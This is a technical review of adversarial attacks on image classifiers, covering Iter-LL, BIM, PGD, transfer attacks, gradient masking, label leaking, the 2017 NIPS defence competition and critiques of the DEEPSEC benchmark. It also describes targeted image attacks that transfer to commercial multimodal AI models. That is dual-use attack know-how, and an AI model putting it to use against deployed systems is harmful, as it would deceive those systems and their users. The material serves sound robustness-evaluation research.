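Cross-entropy, the loss that Iter-LL uses, comes out ahead for the nearest target class but far behind for the farthest. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its gradient, which shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1. The gradient's size alone can't explain the gap, because an attack that uses only the gradient's sign ignores its size, but the direction differs too. Part of each cross-entropy step goes toward lowering the classes that compete most strongly with the target on the source network, and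 another network may have different competing classes.

Extra steps seem to help the attack transfer to other models only when something else limits overfitting to the source model. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), a plain iterative attack with the logit loss, transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, hit its target on 0.1% of images after both 100 and 400 steps. Random resizing and padding raised the figure to 1.5%. Adding a search for flat regions, where small changes to the image do little to weaken the attack, raised it to about 8% to 10%.

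Several later methods therefore change what the attacker differentiates:

- *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports a target-hit rate of 26.1% on Inception v3 when a slightly adversarially trained ResNet-50 supplied the gradients, and 34.2% after an extra round of fine-tuning and averaging.
- *Everywhere Attack* (2025) aims many local regions of the image at the target. With the network VGG16 as the source, this raised the average hit rate of a cross-entropy attack from 0.2% to 10.2%, and the method's improvement was more marked still when the target was always the least likely class.
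- *RaPA* (2025) randomly prunes the source network's parameters, which should stop the perturbation from relying on any particular ones.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) offers a theory that combines the ideas of flat regions and a varied set of source networks.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred attacks under common settings. With ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 16/255, plain BIM still transferred worse than FGSM, fooling Inception v3 on 17.7% of images compared with 32.8% for FGSM. With the same budget, a newer attack called GRA fooled Inception v3 on 81.9% of images and ResNet-50 on 97.5%. An attack can evidently be strong on the source network and also transfer well, so the inverse relationship that Kurakin and colleagues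 suspected in 2016 was specific to their three attacks.

Targeted attacks now transfer to commercial systems too. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested a method designed for transfer on six commercial models that process both images and text, with 100 image pairs per model. The mean success rate rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, but running more steps did not raise it further. It was 82.5% at 400 steps and 84.5% at 500.

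Transfer between models remains difficult at small budgets. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) calls targeted transfer at 4/255 an "overly strict stress test". The high transfer rates for image classifiers mostly come from a budget of 16/255, at which people can often see the change.

### What this means for testing a defence

A researcher who tests a new model on stored Iter-LL images made with another model may mistake an undefended model for a strongly robust one. Kurakin and colleagues' transfer experiment used two undefended copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights. One copy correctly labelled almost none of the Iter-LL images made with it, but the other correctly labelled 68% of the same images. In the other direction, the figure was 65%.

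Blurring or compressing the input can also make a defence look stronger than it is. If the tester attacks the bare network and applies the blur afterwards, the blur may restore the correct classification of most Iter-LL images. But a blur is a weighted average, so an attacker who knows about it can include it in the network and compute gradients through both. JPEG compression is harder to attack this way because it rounds numbers, and the attacker needs an approximate gradient for that step. In either case, the tester has to run the attack on the complete system, including the blur or compression.

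Testers can still use stored images to simulate an attacker who has no access to the model, but Iter-LL is a poor choice for making them because attacks designed to transfer between models give a harder test. Wang and colleagues also recommend saving the images in a standard format such as PNG or JPG before testing.

Transfer also depends on the source network, the one used to make the altered images. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine untargeted transfer attacks across 181 models. Attacks on defended models generally worked better when the source network was defended too, and tests that used only undefended sources understated the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73. A tester with stored images should therefore try both kinds of source, and also run the same images through an undefended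 network that was not used to make them. If that network scores about as well as the defended one, the test shows no benefit from the defence.

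## Testing adversarially trained ImageNet models

Iter-LL was first used to test a defence in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, where Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on adversarial examples and then attacked it. The training seemed to work almost perfectly against one-step attacks but did almost nothing against Iter-LL.

### The 2016 training recipe

Kurakin and colleagues used 50 machines, each working through batches of 32 photographs. In every batch they replaced 16 of the photographs with Step-LL versions, made with the network's current weights, and then updated the weights to reduce this loss:

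$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k) + \lambda k}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{clean}} J(X_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{altered}} J(X_i^{adv}, y_i)\right)$$

Here $m = 32$ is the batch size, $k = 16$ is the number of altered images, and $\lambda = 0.3$ is the weight of an altered image relative to a clean one. The labels $y_i$ are always the correct ones. With these settings, the altered images make up about 23% of the total weight.

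Networks trained at a single budget became robust only at that budget, so Kurakin and colleagues drew a new budget for each image. They used a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, truncated to the range 0 to 16. About 72% of these budgets are below 8, so most training images were changed far less than those in the hardest test.

Training ran for about 150,000 updates, the first 10,000 on clean images only. Step-LL adds one forward and one backward pass for half of the images, which increases the computation needed for training by about 50%. Twenty-step Iter-LL would have required about 11 times as much computation per update as ordinary training.

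Training on random noise did not improve robustness to FGSM. After 90,000 updates, a network trained on random sign changes was 32.7% accurate under FGSM at a budget of 16, compared with 36.7% for a network with no such training. Altering all 32 images in each training batch instead of 16 hardly helped against Step-LL and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

### One step against twenty

The table gives the adversarially trained network's top-1 accuracy, with the change from the undefended network in brackets. Its accuracy on clean images was about 77.5%, less than one percentage point below the undefended network's.

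| Attack | $\epsilon = 2$ | $\epsilon = 4$ | $\epsilon = 8$ | $\epsilon = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | 73.5% (+42.7) | 74.0% (+46.8) | 74.5% (+47.3) | 73.9% (+44.4) |
| Iter-LL | 29.1% (+5.8) | 7.5% (+2.0) | 3.0% (+1.2) | 1.5% (+0.8) |
| BIM | 30.0% (−1.4) | 25.2% (−2.9) | 23.5% (−2.9) | 23.2% (−2.7) |

At a budget of 16, adversarial training raised accuracy on Step-LL images from 29.5% to 73.9%. Under Iter-LL, which has the same target and budget, the trained network classified only 1.5% correctly, or about 750 of the 50,000 images. Under BIM, it did slightly worse than the undefended network. Images that fool the trained network therefore still existed within the budget, but a single gradient step no longer found them.

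Larger networks helped mainly against one-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues varied the width of Inception v3 from half to twice the usual number of filters. At double width, the adversarially trained network was nearly as accurate on one-step adversarial images as on clean ones, but accuracy under iterative attacks was far lower at every width.

They also tried other activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions inside a network. One of these raised accuracy under Iter-LL from 8.0% to 25.8% at a budget of 4, but only from 1.6% to 2.4% at 16, and it lowered clean accuracy by about two points. Iter-LL takes only five steps at a budget of 4, so the new function may merely have slowed the attack. A longer run at the same budget would have shown whether it did.

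### Label leaking

A network trained and tested on FGSM labelled 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 87.0% of images attacked at a budget of 16. The attack must have corrected the network's labels for at least 5,200 of the 50,000 validation images.

Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, and its single sign step makes a simple, predictable change, so the network can learn during training to infer the label from the perturbation. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack used the true label, but wrongly when it did not.

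Step-LL avoids the problem because it uses only the clean image and the network, so its output can't contain information about the right answer that the clean image lacked. As expected, a network trained and tested on Step-LL scored lower on adversarial images at a budget of 16 (72.0%) than on clean images (77.3%). Kurakin and colleagues therefore advised against testing with FGSM or any other one-step method that uses the true label, and suggested replacing that label with the network's own prediction.

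The effect also vanished with iterative attacks, even though BIM uses the true label at every step. The researchers presume that many small steps give more varied and less predictable perturbations, so the network has no simple pattern to learn. Iter-LL is protected both because it is iterative and because it targets the least likely class instead of using the true label.

Measured robustness depends on the test attack as well as the training attack. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network on examples from Step-LL, which does not use the true label. The network's accuracy was 92.6% on clean images and 97.9% on images attacked with FGSM, but zero against seven-step PGD.

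Label leaking is easy to spot when it raises accuracy above the clean figure, but it can be too small to do so. Kurakin and colleagues went back to the MNIST network from the 2014 FGSM paper and found that it leaked at most 79 labels out of 10,000, far fewer than the errors the attack caused. They think this is why the effect had not been noticed earlier. A test can also be badly misleading without label leaking, as the 73.9% accuracy under Step-LL shows.

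### How one-step training masks gradients

Tramèr and colleagues explained that figure by examining the objective of one-step training. The training adjusts the weights to make $J(X^{adv}, y_{true})$ small, where $X^{adv}$ is the output of a one-step attack on the same network. The weights affect this loss in two ways, because they determine both how the network classifies the altered image and how harmful that image is. Two very different networks can therefore achieve a low loss.

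In a robust network, even the worst image within the budget has a low loss:

$$J(X^{adv}, y_{true}) \approx \max_{\|X' - X\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(X', y_{true}) \approx 0.$$

In a network with gradient masking, the one-step attack merely misses the harmful images:

$$J(X^{adv}, y_{true}) \ll \max_{\|X' - X\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(X', y_{true}).$$

The training loss is the same in both cases, so nothing in the procedure favours robustness over masking.

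Tramèr and colleagues examined the network from the 2016 experiment and found gradient masking. Step-LL reached only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack could produce, down from 19% on the undefended network. The average cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, making them nearly orthogonal.

The gradients were larger on the adversarially trained network than on the undefended one, averaging 0.17 compared with 0.10. The problem was that the loss curved so sharply near each image that its slope there was a poor guide to its shape across the rest of the allowed perturbation range.

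Two further results support this reading. Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of Step-LL images made on the undefended Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those made on the adversarially trained network. The training had weakened the attack itself, so its images did less harm to other networks too. The trained network also misclassified more Step-LL images made on Inception v4 (36.3%) than images made with its own gradients (26.6%). An attacker who knows the weights should never do worse than one who doesn't, so this ordering is a warning sign in any test.

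### A random first step

If the misleading slope exists only close to the image, an attacker can move away before measuring it. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on this idea, called R+Step-LL. It spends half the budget on a random step and the other half on a gradient step:

$$X' = X + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(r), \qquad X^{adv} = X' - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{X'} J(X', y_{LL})\right)$$

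Here $r$ is Gaussian noise, so the first step moves each pixel value up or down at random. The attack still computes only one gradient. The table compares top-1 error rates at a budget of 16. Both networks mislabel about 22% of clean images.

| Attack | Gradients of the attacked network | Undefended Inception v3 | Trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL images from Inception v4 | 0 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
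| Step-LL | 1 | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| R+Step-LL | 1 | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Iter-LL, two steps | 2 | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Iter-LL, twenty steps | 20 | 99.3% | 98.5% |

The last row comes from Kurakin and colleagues' test on all 50,000 validation images, and the others from 10,000 images.

R+Step-LL beats the two-step attack on the trained network, even though it computes one fewer gradient. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the network's gradients at the clean image are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples.

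A made-up case with one pixel value shows how this can happen. Suppose the target class's probability rises steadily as the value increases from 16 levels below its original to 16 above, except within half a level of the original, where the probability falls.

- Step-LL reads the reversed slope and moves the value to −16, the worst place for the attacker.
- Two-step Iter-LL moves to −8, reads the true slope there and returns to 0, so it gains nothing.
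- R+Step-LL starts from −8 or +8 at random, reads the true slope in either case, and ends at 0 or +16.

This one-pixel example can't show why twenty small steps succeed, because the steps would only move the pixel back and forth between 0 and −1. In a real image, hundreds of thousands of values change together. Some of them probably move in the right direction from the start, and a few steps are enough to move the image out of the curved region.

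The masking did not affect all images equally. For each of 500 correctly classified images, Tramèr and colleagues searched for mutually perpendicular perturbations that followed the gradient and fooled the network. At perturbation budgets of 10 and 16, they found none for about 80% of the images. For most of the others, they found at least 90.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues' defence is meant to discourage gradient masking by training the network partly on adversarial images made by attacking other networks. Those networks' weights are fixed, so the network being trained can't weaken the attacks and has to learn to classify the images correctly.

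They call the method ensemble adversarial training. For each batch, the program randomly picks a source, either the network in training or one of several fixed, pretrained networks, and replaces half the batch with Step-LL images made on that source. To test the trained network, they attacked it with images made on three networks that had played no part in training, using 20 combinations of attack and source, and recorded the worst result. The table gives top-1 error rates at a budget of 16.

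| Network and training | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
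| Inception ResNet v2, one-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The ensemble method cut the worst error rate under transferred attacks by about seven percentage points on both architectures. The larger network, Inception ResNet v2, won the first round of the 2017 defence competition.

The error rate under white-box Step-LL went up. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the smaller share of white-box Step-LL images in training, but part of the rise is probably a good sign, because the attack was working normally again. With three fixed networks, Step-LL reached 18% of the loss of an iterative attack, almost the same as on an undefended network. Two-step Iter-LL was also stronger than R+Step-LL again.

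The network trained with ensemble adversarial training had unmasked gradients, but it was not robust to an attacker who could use them. Tramèr and colleagues report that white-box Iter-LL caused about as many errors on it as on the 2016 network. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) later reported accuracy under white-box attack of 1.3% for ensemble adversarial training and 1.5% for the 2016 network.

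The gain against transferred attacks also depended on which network was used to make the adversarial images. The original tests used only undefended networks, and the lowest accuracy of an ensemble-trained Inception v3 was 66.6%. Kannan and colleagues made images on a network trained against multi-step attacks, using an iterative attack with random targets. The Inception model's accuracy on these images was 47.1%.

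### Training on multi-step attacks

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tried to defend a network by training it on the kind of attack that breaks it. They gave up because the training took a lot of computation, significantly reduced accuracy on clean images and brought no robustness. They thought a much larger network might be necessary.

Kannan and colleagues tried adversarial training again, this time with PGD, using 53 machines for about six days. Their Inception v3 network was 3.9% accurate under the worst of eight kinds of attack, including Iter-LL, at perturbation budgets up to 16. Adding logit pairing, a loss term that penalises differences between the network's scores for a clean image and its altered version, raised this accuracy to 27.9%.

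None of those attacks took more than ten steps. The reported figures for the undefended network and the 2016 defence exactly match Kurakin and colleagues' twenty-step Iter-LL results in both top-1 and top-5 accuracy, so they probably come from that earlier paper. If so, the older networks faced twice as many steps as the new one.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, found that the released network lost much of its accuracy when they raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 100. With up to 1,000 steps, its accuracy fell to 0.6% under attacks with random targets and 0.1% under untargeted attacks. Plots of the loss sometimes showed a bumpy dip close to the image, which slowed the attack but did not remove the adversarial examples.

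Kannan and colleagues replied privately that their published figure came from other networks, which they had not released. But Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, rebuilt the defence using the settings in Kannan and colleagues' paper, and its accuracy also collapsed, from 38.1% against a ten-step attack to 2.1% against a 2,000-step one.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) achieved much greater robustness in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They trained ResNet-152 on 30-step PGD with random targets and no clean images, which took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs. At a perturbation budget of 16, the network kept 52.5% accuracy under ten attack steps and 39.2% under 2,000. Adding layers that smooth the network's internal signals raised accuracy under 2,000 steps to 42.6%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from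 78.9% to 62.3% in the network without these layers.

Xie and Yuille traced much of the difference to the clean images in the batch. These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales internal values by the mean and variance across a batch. Clean and altered images produce quite different statistics, so pooled statistics fit neither well. The table shows accuracy under 2,000-step PGD with random targets for three ways of training ResNet-152.

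| Attack steps in training | Clean and altered, shared normalisation | Altered only | Clean and altered, separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20.9% | 39.2% | 38.3% |
| 20 | 13.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 36.8% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 35.9% | 31.2% |

This may explain the failure in 2016. Kurakin and colleagues had recommended mixed batches because their network used batch normalisation, and these worked well for one-step training. Training with iterative attacks on mixed batches leaves almost no robustness unless the attack runs for many steps. The 3.2% for ten steps is also close to Kannan and colleagues' 3.9%, although the networks and test attacks differed.

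Network size also mattered, as Kurakin and colleagues had guessed. Increasing the depth from 152 to 338 layers raised accuracy under attack by 2.4 points, while the same increase in ordinary training raised accuracy on clean images by 0.5 points.

All of these multi-step results except Engstrom and colleagues' 0.1% come from targeted attacks, and relying on them turned out to be a serious weakness. When Wang and Zhang ran 100-step PGD on the ResNet-152 without smoothing layers, its accuracy was 41.7% with random targets but 7.3% with no target. Na and colleagues had seen a similar gap on MNIST networks trained against a targeted attack.

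Testing with a least-likely target probably overstates such a network's robustness even more than testing with a random target does. Wang and Zhang tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM from random starting points and measured 55.8% accuracy under FGSM, 55.4% under a one-step attack aimed at the most probable wrong class, and 75.5% under Step-LL. They did not run the same comparison with many steps.

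### One-step training with a better random start

One-step training later proved usable at smaller budgets. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, started each training perturbation at a uniformly random point within the budget, took one FGSM step of 1.25 times the budget, and clipped the result. Training took 12 hours on four GPUs and produced a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts was 43.4% at a budget of 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255.

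The details of the random start decide whether the method works. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Wong and colleagues measured these accuracies under the same strong attack:

| Starting point in training | Step size | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 0.0% |
| Random | 8/255 | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 0.0% |

This failure is called catastrophic overfitting because accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero during training. It is the kind of gradient masking that Tramèr and colleagues described. Stopping training early can preserve some of the robustness.

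Tramèr and colleagues had also trained a network on MNIST with their own random-first-step attack. It scored over 90% against that attack and 18.0% against 20-step PGD. Wong and colleagues think the perturbations were too uniform. The attack uses half its budget on a random step and half on a step along the gradient, so each pixel value either stays the same or changes by the full budget, and the network never trains on anything in between. In Wong and colleagues' version, about 62% of values change by the full budget and the rest are spread over the range below it.

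*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, also from 2020, disputes that explanation. It argues that a random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, and a single gradient is more accurate over a shorter distance. Both explanations fit the failure at a step of 16/255, which pushes every value to the edge and so makes the perturbation both uniform and as long as possible. A random start also helps less as the budget grows. At 16/255, one-step training with a random start gave 22.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.7% for training on ten-step PGD.

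Most ImageNet work has since moved to smaller budgets. The toolkit *EasyRobust* (2025), for example, reports accuracy at 4/255 under AutoAttack, a quarter of the budget at which Iter-LL broke the 2016 network.

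## Use in defence papers, a competition and a test platform

Other researchers soon began testing their own defences with Iter-LL. Its early result on ImageNet must have helped, since even *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a broad survey, mentions the loss of accuracy it caused in Inception v3 with very small perturbations. The attack also had several practical advantages.

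### Why testers adopted it

Iter-LL doesn't use the true label to make its images, so it avoids label leaking. The tester still needs true labels to score the result.

Kurakin and colleagues' rule also fixed the step size and the number of steps, so readers could, in principle, repeat a test described only as "Iter-LL at a budget of 16".

The attack also required only modest computation. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* places iterative sign attacks between the search that Szegedy and colleagues used, which often succeeds but takes a lot of computation, and FGSM, which takes little but often fails, especially when the defender expects it. A few dozen sign steps are a good compromise because each one moves the full step size even where the gradient is small. Carlini and Wagner's attack is stronger but can need thousands of iterations per image, according to *Adversarial Perturbations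 Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space* (2020). At 2,000 iterations per image, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 100 million gradients, compared with a million for Iter-LL at a budget of 16.

CleverHans, the shared library of attacks, supplied most of the code, and anyone who preferred to write the attack loop themselves could check it against the library's version. Kurakin and Goodfellow helped write the CleverHans technical report.

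### Scores from different papers

Later papers changed the settings in the published rule, so their scores are not comparable. The table lists Iter-LL scores from five studies, with budgets on the 0 to 255 scale. The newest scores come from *DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019), a platform for comparing attacks and defences.

| Study | Defence | Images | Budget | Steps | Source of gradients | Accuracy under Iter-LL |
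|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, 2016 | Step-LL training | ImageNet | 16 | 20 | Defended network | 1.5% |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2017 | The same network | ImageNet | 16 | 2 | Defended network | 41.7% |
| Na and colleagues, 2017 | Step-LL training | MNIST | 76.5 | About 80 | Defended network | 89.0% |
| Kannan and colleagues, 2018 | PGD training with logit pairing | ImageNet | Up to 16 | At most 10 | Defended network | At least 27.9% |
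| Ling and colleagues, 2019 | PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 25.5 | Not stated | Undefended network | 83.7% |

The 2016 network appears twice, with the same budget and access but different numbers of steps. A paper that gave only the two-step figure would make the defence look fairly good.

Na and colleagues' 89.0% is for handwritten digits in ten classes, so it can't be compared with an ImageNet score. The same network did much worse under BIM. Kannan and colleagues' 27.9% is the accuracy under the worst of eight attacks, so accuracy under Iter-LL alone can't have been lower.

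The DEEPSEC score of 83.7% was measured on images altered using an undefended network, so it is much weaker evidence of robustness than the same score under a white-box attack would be. Even an undefended copy of Inception v3 had labelled about two-thirds of transferred Iter-LL images correctly, although that test used different data and budgets. The number of steps is missing because DEEPSEC's list of settings omits it for every gradient-based attack, as Carlini noted in a draft critique of the platform.

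By 2020, PGD had largely replaced Iter-LL as the standard attack for testing defences. *Adversarial Perturbations Prevail in the Y-Channel of the YCbCr Color Space* describes Iter-LL among the known attacks but calls PGD a benchmark for many defences. The change was easy because PGD runs nearly the same loop. The least likely class has lasted longer as a target in research on transfer, where *Everywhere Attack* still used it in 2025.

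It is unclear how many new defence papers still report Iter-LL scores. A good score would add little, because well over half of the more than 200 defence papers Carlini counted in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* had already introduced a defence that works against existing attacks.

### The 2017 competition

Researchers who test their own defence have little reason to look hard for an attack that breaks it. For the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference, Google Brain organised a competition in which independent teams wrote the attacks and the defences. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, who had introduced Iter-LL, worked at Google Brain and wrote the report on the competition with several of the leading teams.

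The organisers collected new photographs that fitted ImageNet's classes, so that nobody could tune a program to images already in circulation. They released 1,000 for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final. A pretrained ImageNet classifier proposed the labels and people checked them. This procedure probably favoured photographs that ordinary networks classify correctly, so scores above 90% on this set shouldn't be compared with Inception v3's 78% on the standard validation set.

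The competition had three tracks, for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. The attacks were black-box, and attackers could not query the defences while making their images. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers drew a perturbation budget at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. They gave it to the attack program and clipped the output to fit, so an attack couldn't gain by exceeding it. Each program had 500 seconds per batch.

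The organisers supplied the target class for every image in the targeted track, so Iter-LL was not used in its original form. They provided a baseline that differs from it only in the target class.

The competition results list the attack as "Iter. T. C. 20", which presumably means 20 steps. It hit the target on 20.0% of attempts and ranked 24th, while the winning attack reached 40.2%. It took a median of 127 seconds per batch, compared with 17 seconds for the untargeted FGSM baseline.

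A 20% hit rate is low for an attack that almost always succeeds on a network whose gradients it can compute. The team that won both attack tracks found that its targeted attacks did not transfer to other networks, so it attacked several widely used public networks, hoping that defenders had built on them. The baseline's successes may likewise have come mostly from defences that reused the network it attacked. Every targeted attack in the contest had a hit rate of zero against at least one defence.

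### Average and worst-case scores

The organisers ranked each defence $d$ by its average accuracy over all attacks:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\right]$$

Here $A$ is the set of attacks, $N$ is the number of images, $I_k$ is an image and $y_k$ is its true label. The bracket is 1 if the defence gives the right label and 0 if it doesn't. After the competition, the organisers also computed a worst-case score, which replaces the average over attacks with the minimum:

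$$\text{worst}(d) = \frac{1}{N} \min_{a \in A} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\right]$$

| Rank | Defence | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL (denoiser) | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Baseline (ensemble adversarial training) | 77.3% | 1.9% |

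The winning defence labelled 95.3% of altered images correctly on average, but only 11.8% under one attack. The defence ranked 24th had the best worst-case score of all 107 entries, at 53.6%.

Such failures barely affect the average because each attack has little weight. The winner's raw score was 691,044 correct labels. Dividing that by its average accuracy gives 725,000 labelled images, or 145 attacks on 5,000 images each. An attack that fooled the defence on every image would therefore have lowered its average by at most 0.7 points. Without the attack that reduced its accuracy to 11.8%, the winner's average would have been 95.9%.

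The pool of attacks also included targeted ones, which were generally much weaker than untargeted ones. A defence's average score therefore depends on how many weak attacks people entered, whereas a real attacker would choose the strongest. The baseline defence, an Inception ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training, averaged 77.3% across all attacks but scored only 1.9% against the strongest one. Its weights were public, so attackers could compute its gradients on their own copies, and the winning attack teams did so.

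Even the worst-case scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because attackers couldn't study the final defences. The 53.6% comes from the best of about 145 attacks, nearly all written without knowledge of that defence.

### The winning denoiser

The winning defence tried to clean the image before classifying it. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, describe the method. A neural network $D$ estimates the adversarial noise in an image $X$, the program subtracts the estimate, and an ordinary classifier $f$ labels the result:

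$$\hat{X} = X - D(X), \qquad \text{prediction} = f(\hat{X})$$

They began by training the denoiser to reproduce the pixels of the clean image. At a budget of 16, it removed more than half of the noise and raised accuracy on images made on Inception v4, but it did not help on images made on Inception v3 and related sources. The remaining noise grew from layer to layer inside the classifier, until near the output the disturbance was almost as large as with no denoiser. They therefore changed the training loss to compare what the classifier computes in a late layer $l$ from the clean and the denoised image:

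$$L = \left\| f_l(\hat{X}) - f_l(X_{clean}) \right\|_1$$

The table gives accuracy at a budget of 16. Each test set mixes FGSM images with images from a four-step iterative attack.

| Defence of Inception v3 | Clean images | Images made on Inception v3 and related sources | Images made on Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Denoiser trained on pixels | 75.3% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
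| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Denoiser trained on the classifier's logits | 76.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |

The new loss made a large difference, and training the denoiser required altered versions of only 30,000 photographs. The denoiser's output contained more pixel noise than the attacked image did, so Liao and colleagues concluded that it partly works by adding helpful perturbations of its own. For the competition, they trained a separate denoiser for each of four classifiers and averaged the logits.

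They call the attacks in the middle column of results white-box, although the attacker computed gradients for the classifiers without the denoiser. They concede in a footnote that the proper term is "oblivious attacks". They also argue that defending against black-box attacks matters more, since attackers rarely have full access to a practical system. The competition results partly support this argument, because the denoiser did very well against most attackers who couldn't see it.

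An attacker who does have the denoiser can include it in the calculation. The change to the loop is small. Where an oblivious attack computes $\nabla_X J(f(X), y)$, this attacker computes

$$\nabla_X J\big(f(X - D(X)),\, y\big).$$

The denoiser is a differentiable network with no randomness, so attackers can backpropagate through it. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, did this when they ran PGD on the released code. With a maximum perturbation of 4/255, a quarter of the largest that Liao and colleagues had tested, the attack reduced accuracy to 0%. When they targeted specific wrong labels, the attack succeeded every time.

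Athalye and Carlini argue that withstanding oblivious attacks is not a useful goal. Carlini had earlier helped define the oblivious attacker as an extremely weak one, to show that some defences failed even against it. The two add that a black-box attacker may know that a defence is in place and lack only its exact parameters.

Athalye and Carlini do not say whether they attacked one denoised classifier or the competition entry's average of four. The average would take more computation to attack, but it is still differentiable, so the attack would probably have succeeded against it too.

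Iter-LL would very likely have exposed the weakness too if someone had run it through the whole system, because it is targeted PGD without the random start, and targeted PGD succeeded every time. In this case, which network the attacker differentiated mattered far more than which of the two similar attacks they used.

### How DEEPSEC tested defences

DEEPSEC was an attempt to replace scattered tests with a common one. It covers 16 attacks, Iter-LL among them, and 13 defences, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ling and colleagues set out the procedure on the project's code page:

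1. Train an undefended network for each dataset and choose clean images at random.
2. Run every attack on the undefended network and save the altered images.
3. Apply each defence to the original network to produce a defended one.
4. Run the saved images through the defended networks.

The DEEPSEC paper's tests measure only how well attacks transfer from an undefended network, although the paper describes the tests as white-box. The attacks finish before the defended networks enter the test, so none uses a defended network's gradients. In a critique published the same year, Carlini compared this to testing one cipher with an attack built for the exact structure of another. He later presented the critique as a poster at the conference where the DEEPSEC paper appeared.

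This design is particularly unkind to Iter-LL, which transferred worst of the 2016 attacks.

Carlini also objects to the averages. DEEPSEC scored each defence by its mean accuracy over many attacks, as the competition had done, but its attacks limited the perturbation in different ways. About half limited the largest change to any pixel value, 45% limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and 5% limited the number of changed pixels. A score of 60% therefore means that a defence survives 60% of the time against someone who picks an attack at random from this mixture, which no attacker would do. On CIFAR-10, a defence called NAT had the highest average, although attacks aimed directly at each defence had already shown it to be less robust than Madry and colleagues' PGD training.

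Carlini also found errors in the code. For four attacks, the published success rates were well below those from other implementations.

| Attack | DEEPSEC | Comparison | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own code on DEEPSEC's network |
| JSMA, which changes only a few pixels | 76% | 95% | CleverHans |
| BIM | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier published work |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier published work |

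The FGSM comparison is the most convincing because it uses the same network. The BIM and PGD rates from earlier work may partly reflect networks that were easier to fool. Iter-LL is BIM with a different target, so although it is not among the four, an error in a shared loop could affect both.

When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. FGSM is deterministic, so the variation presumably came from another part of the procedure, such as the selection of images. DEEPSEC reported no error bars. If other attacks vary as much, the success rates of two attacks could differ by nearly 20 points by chance.

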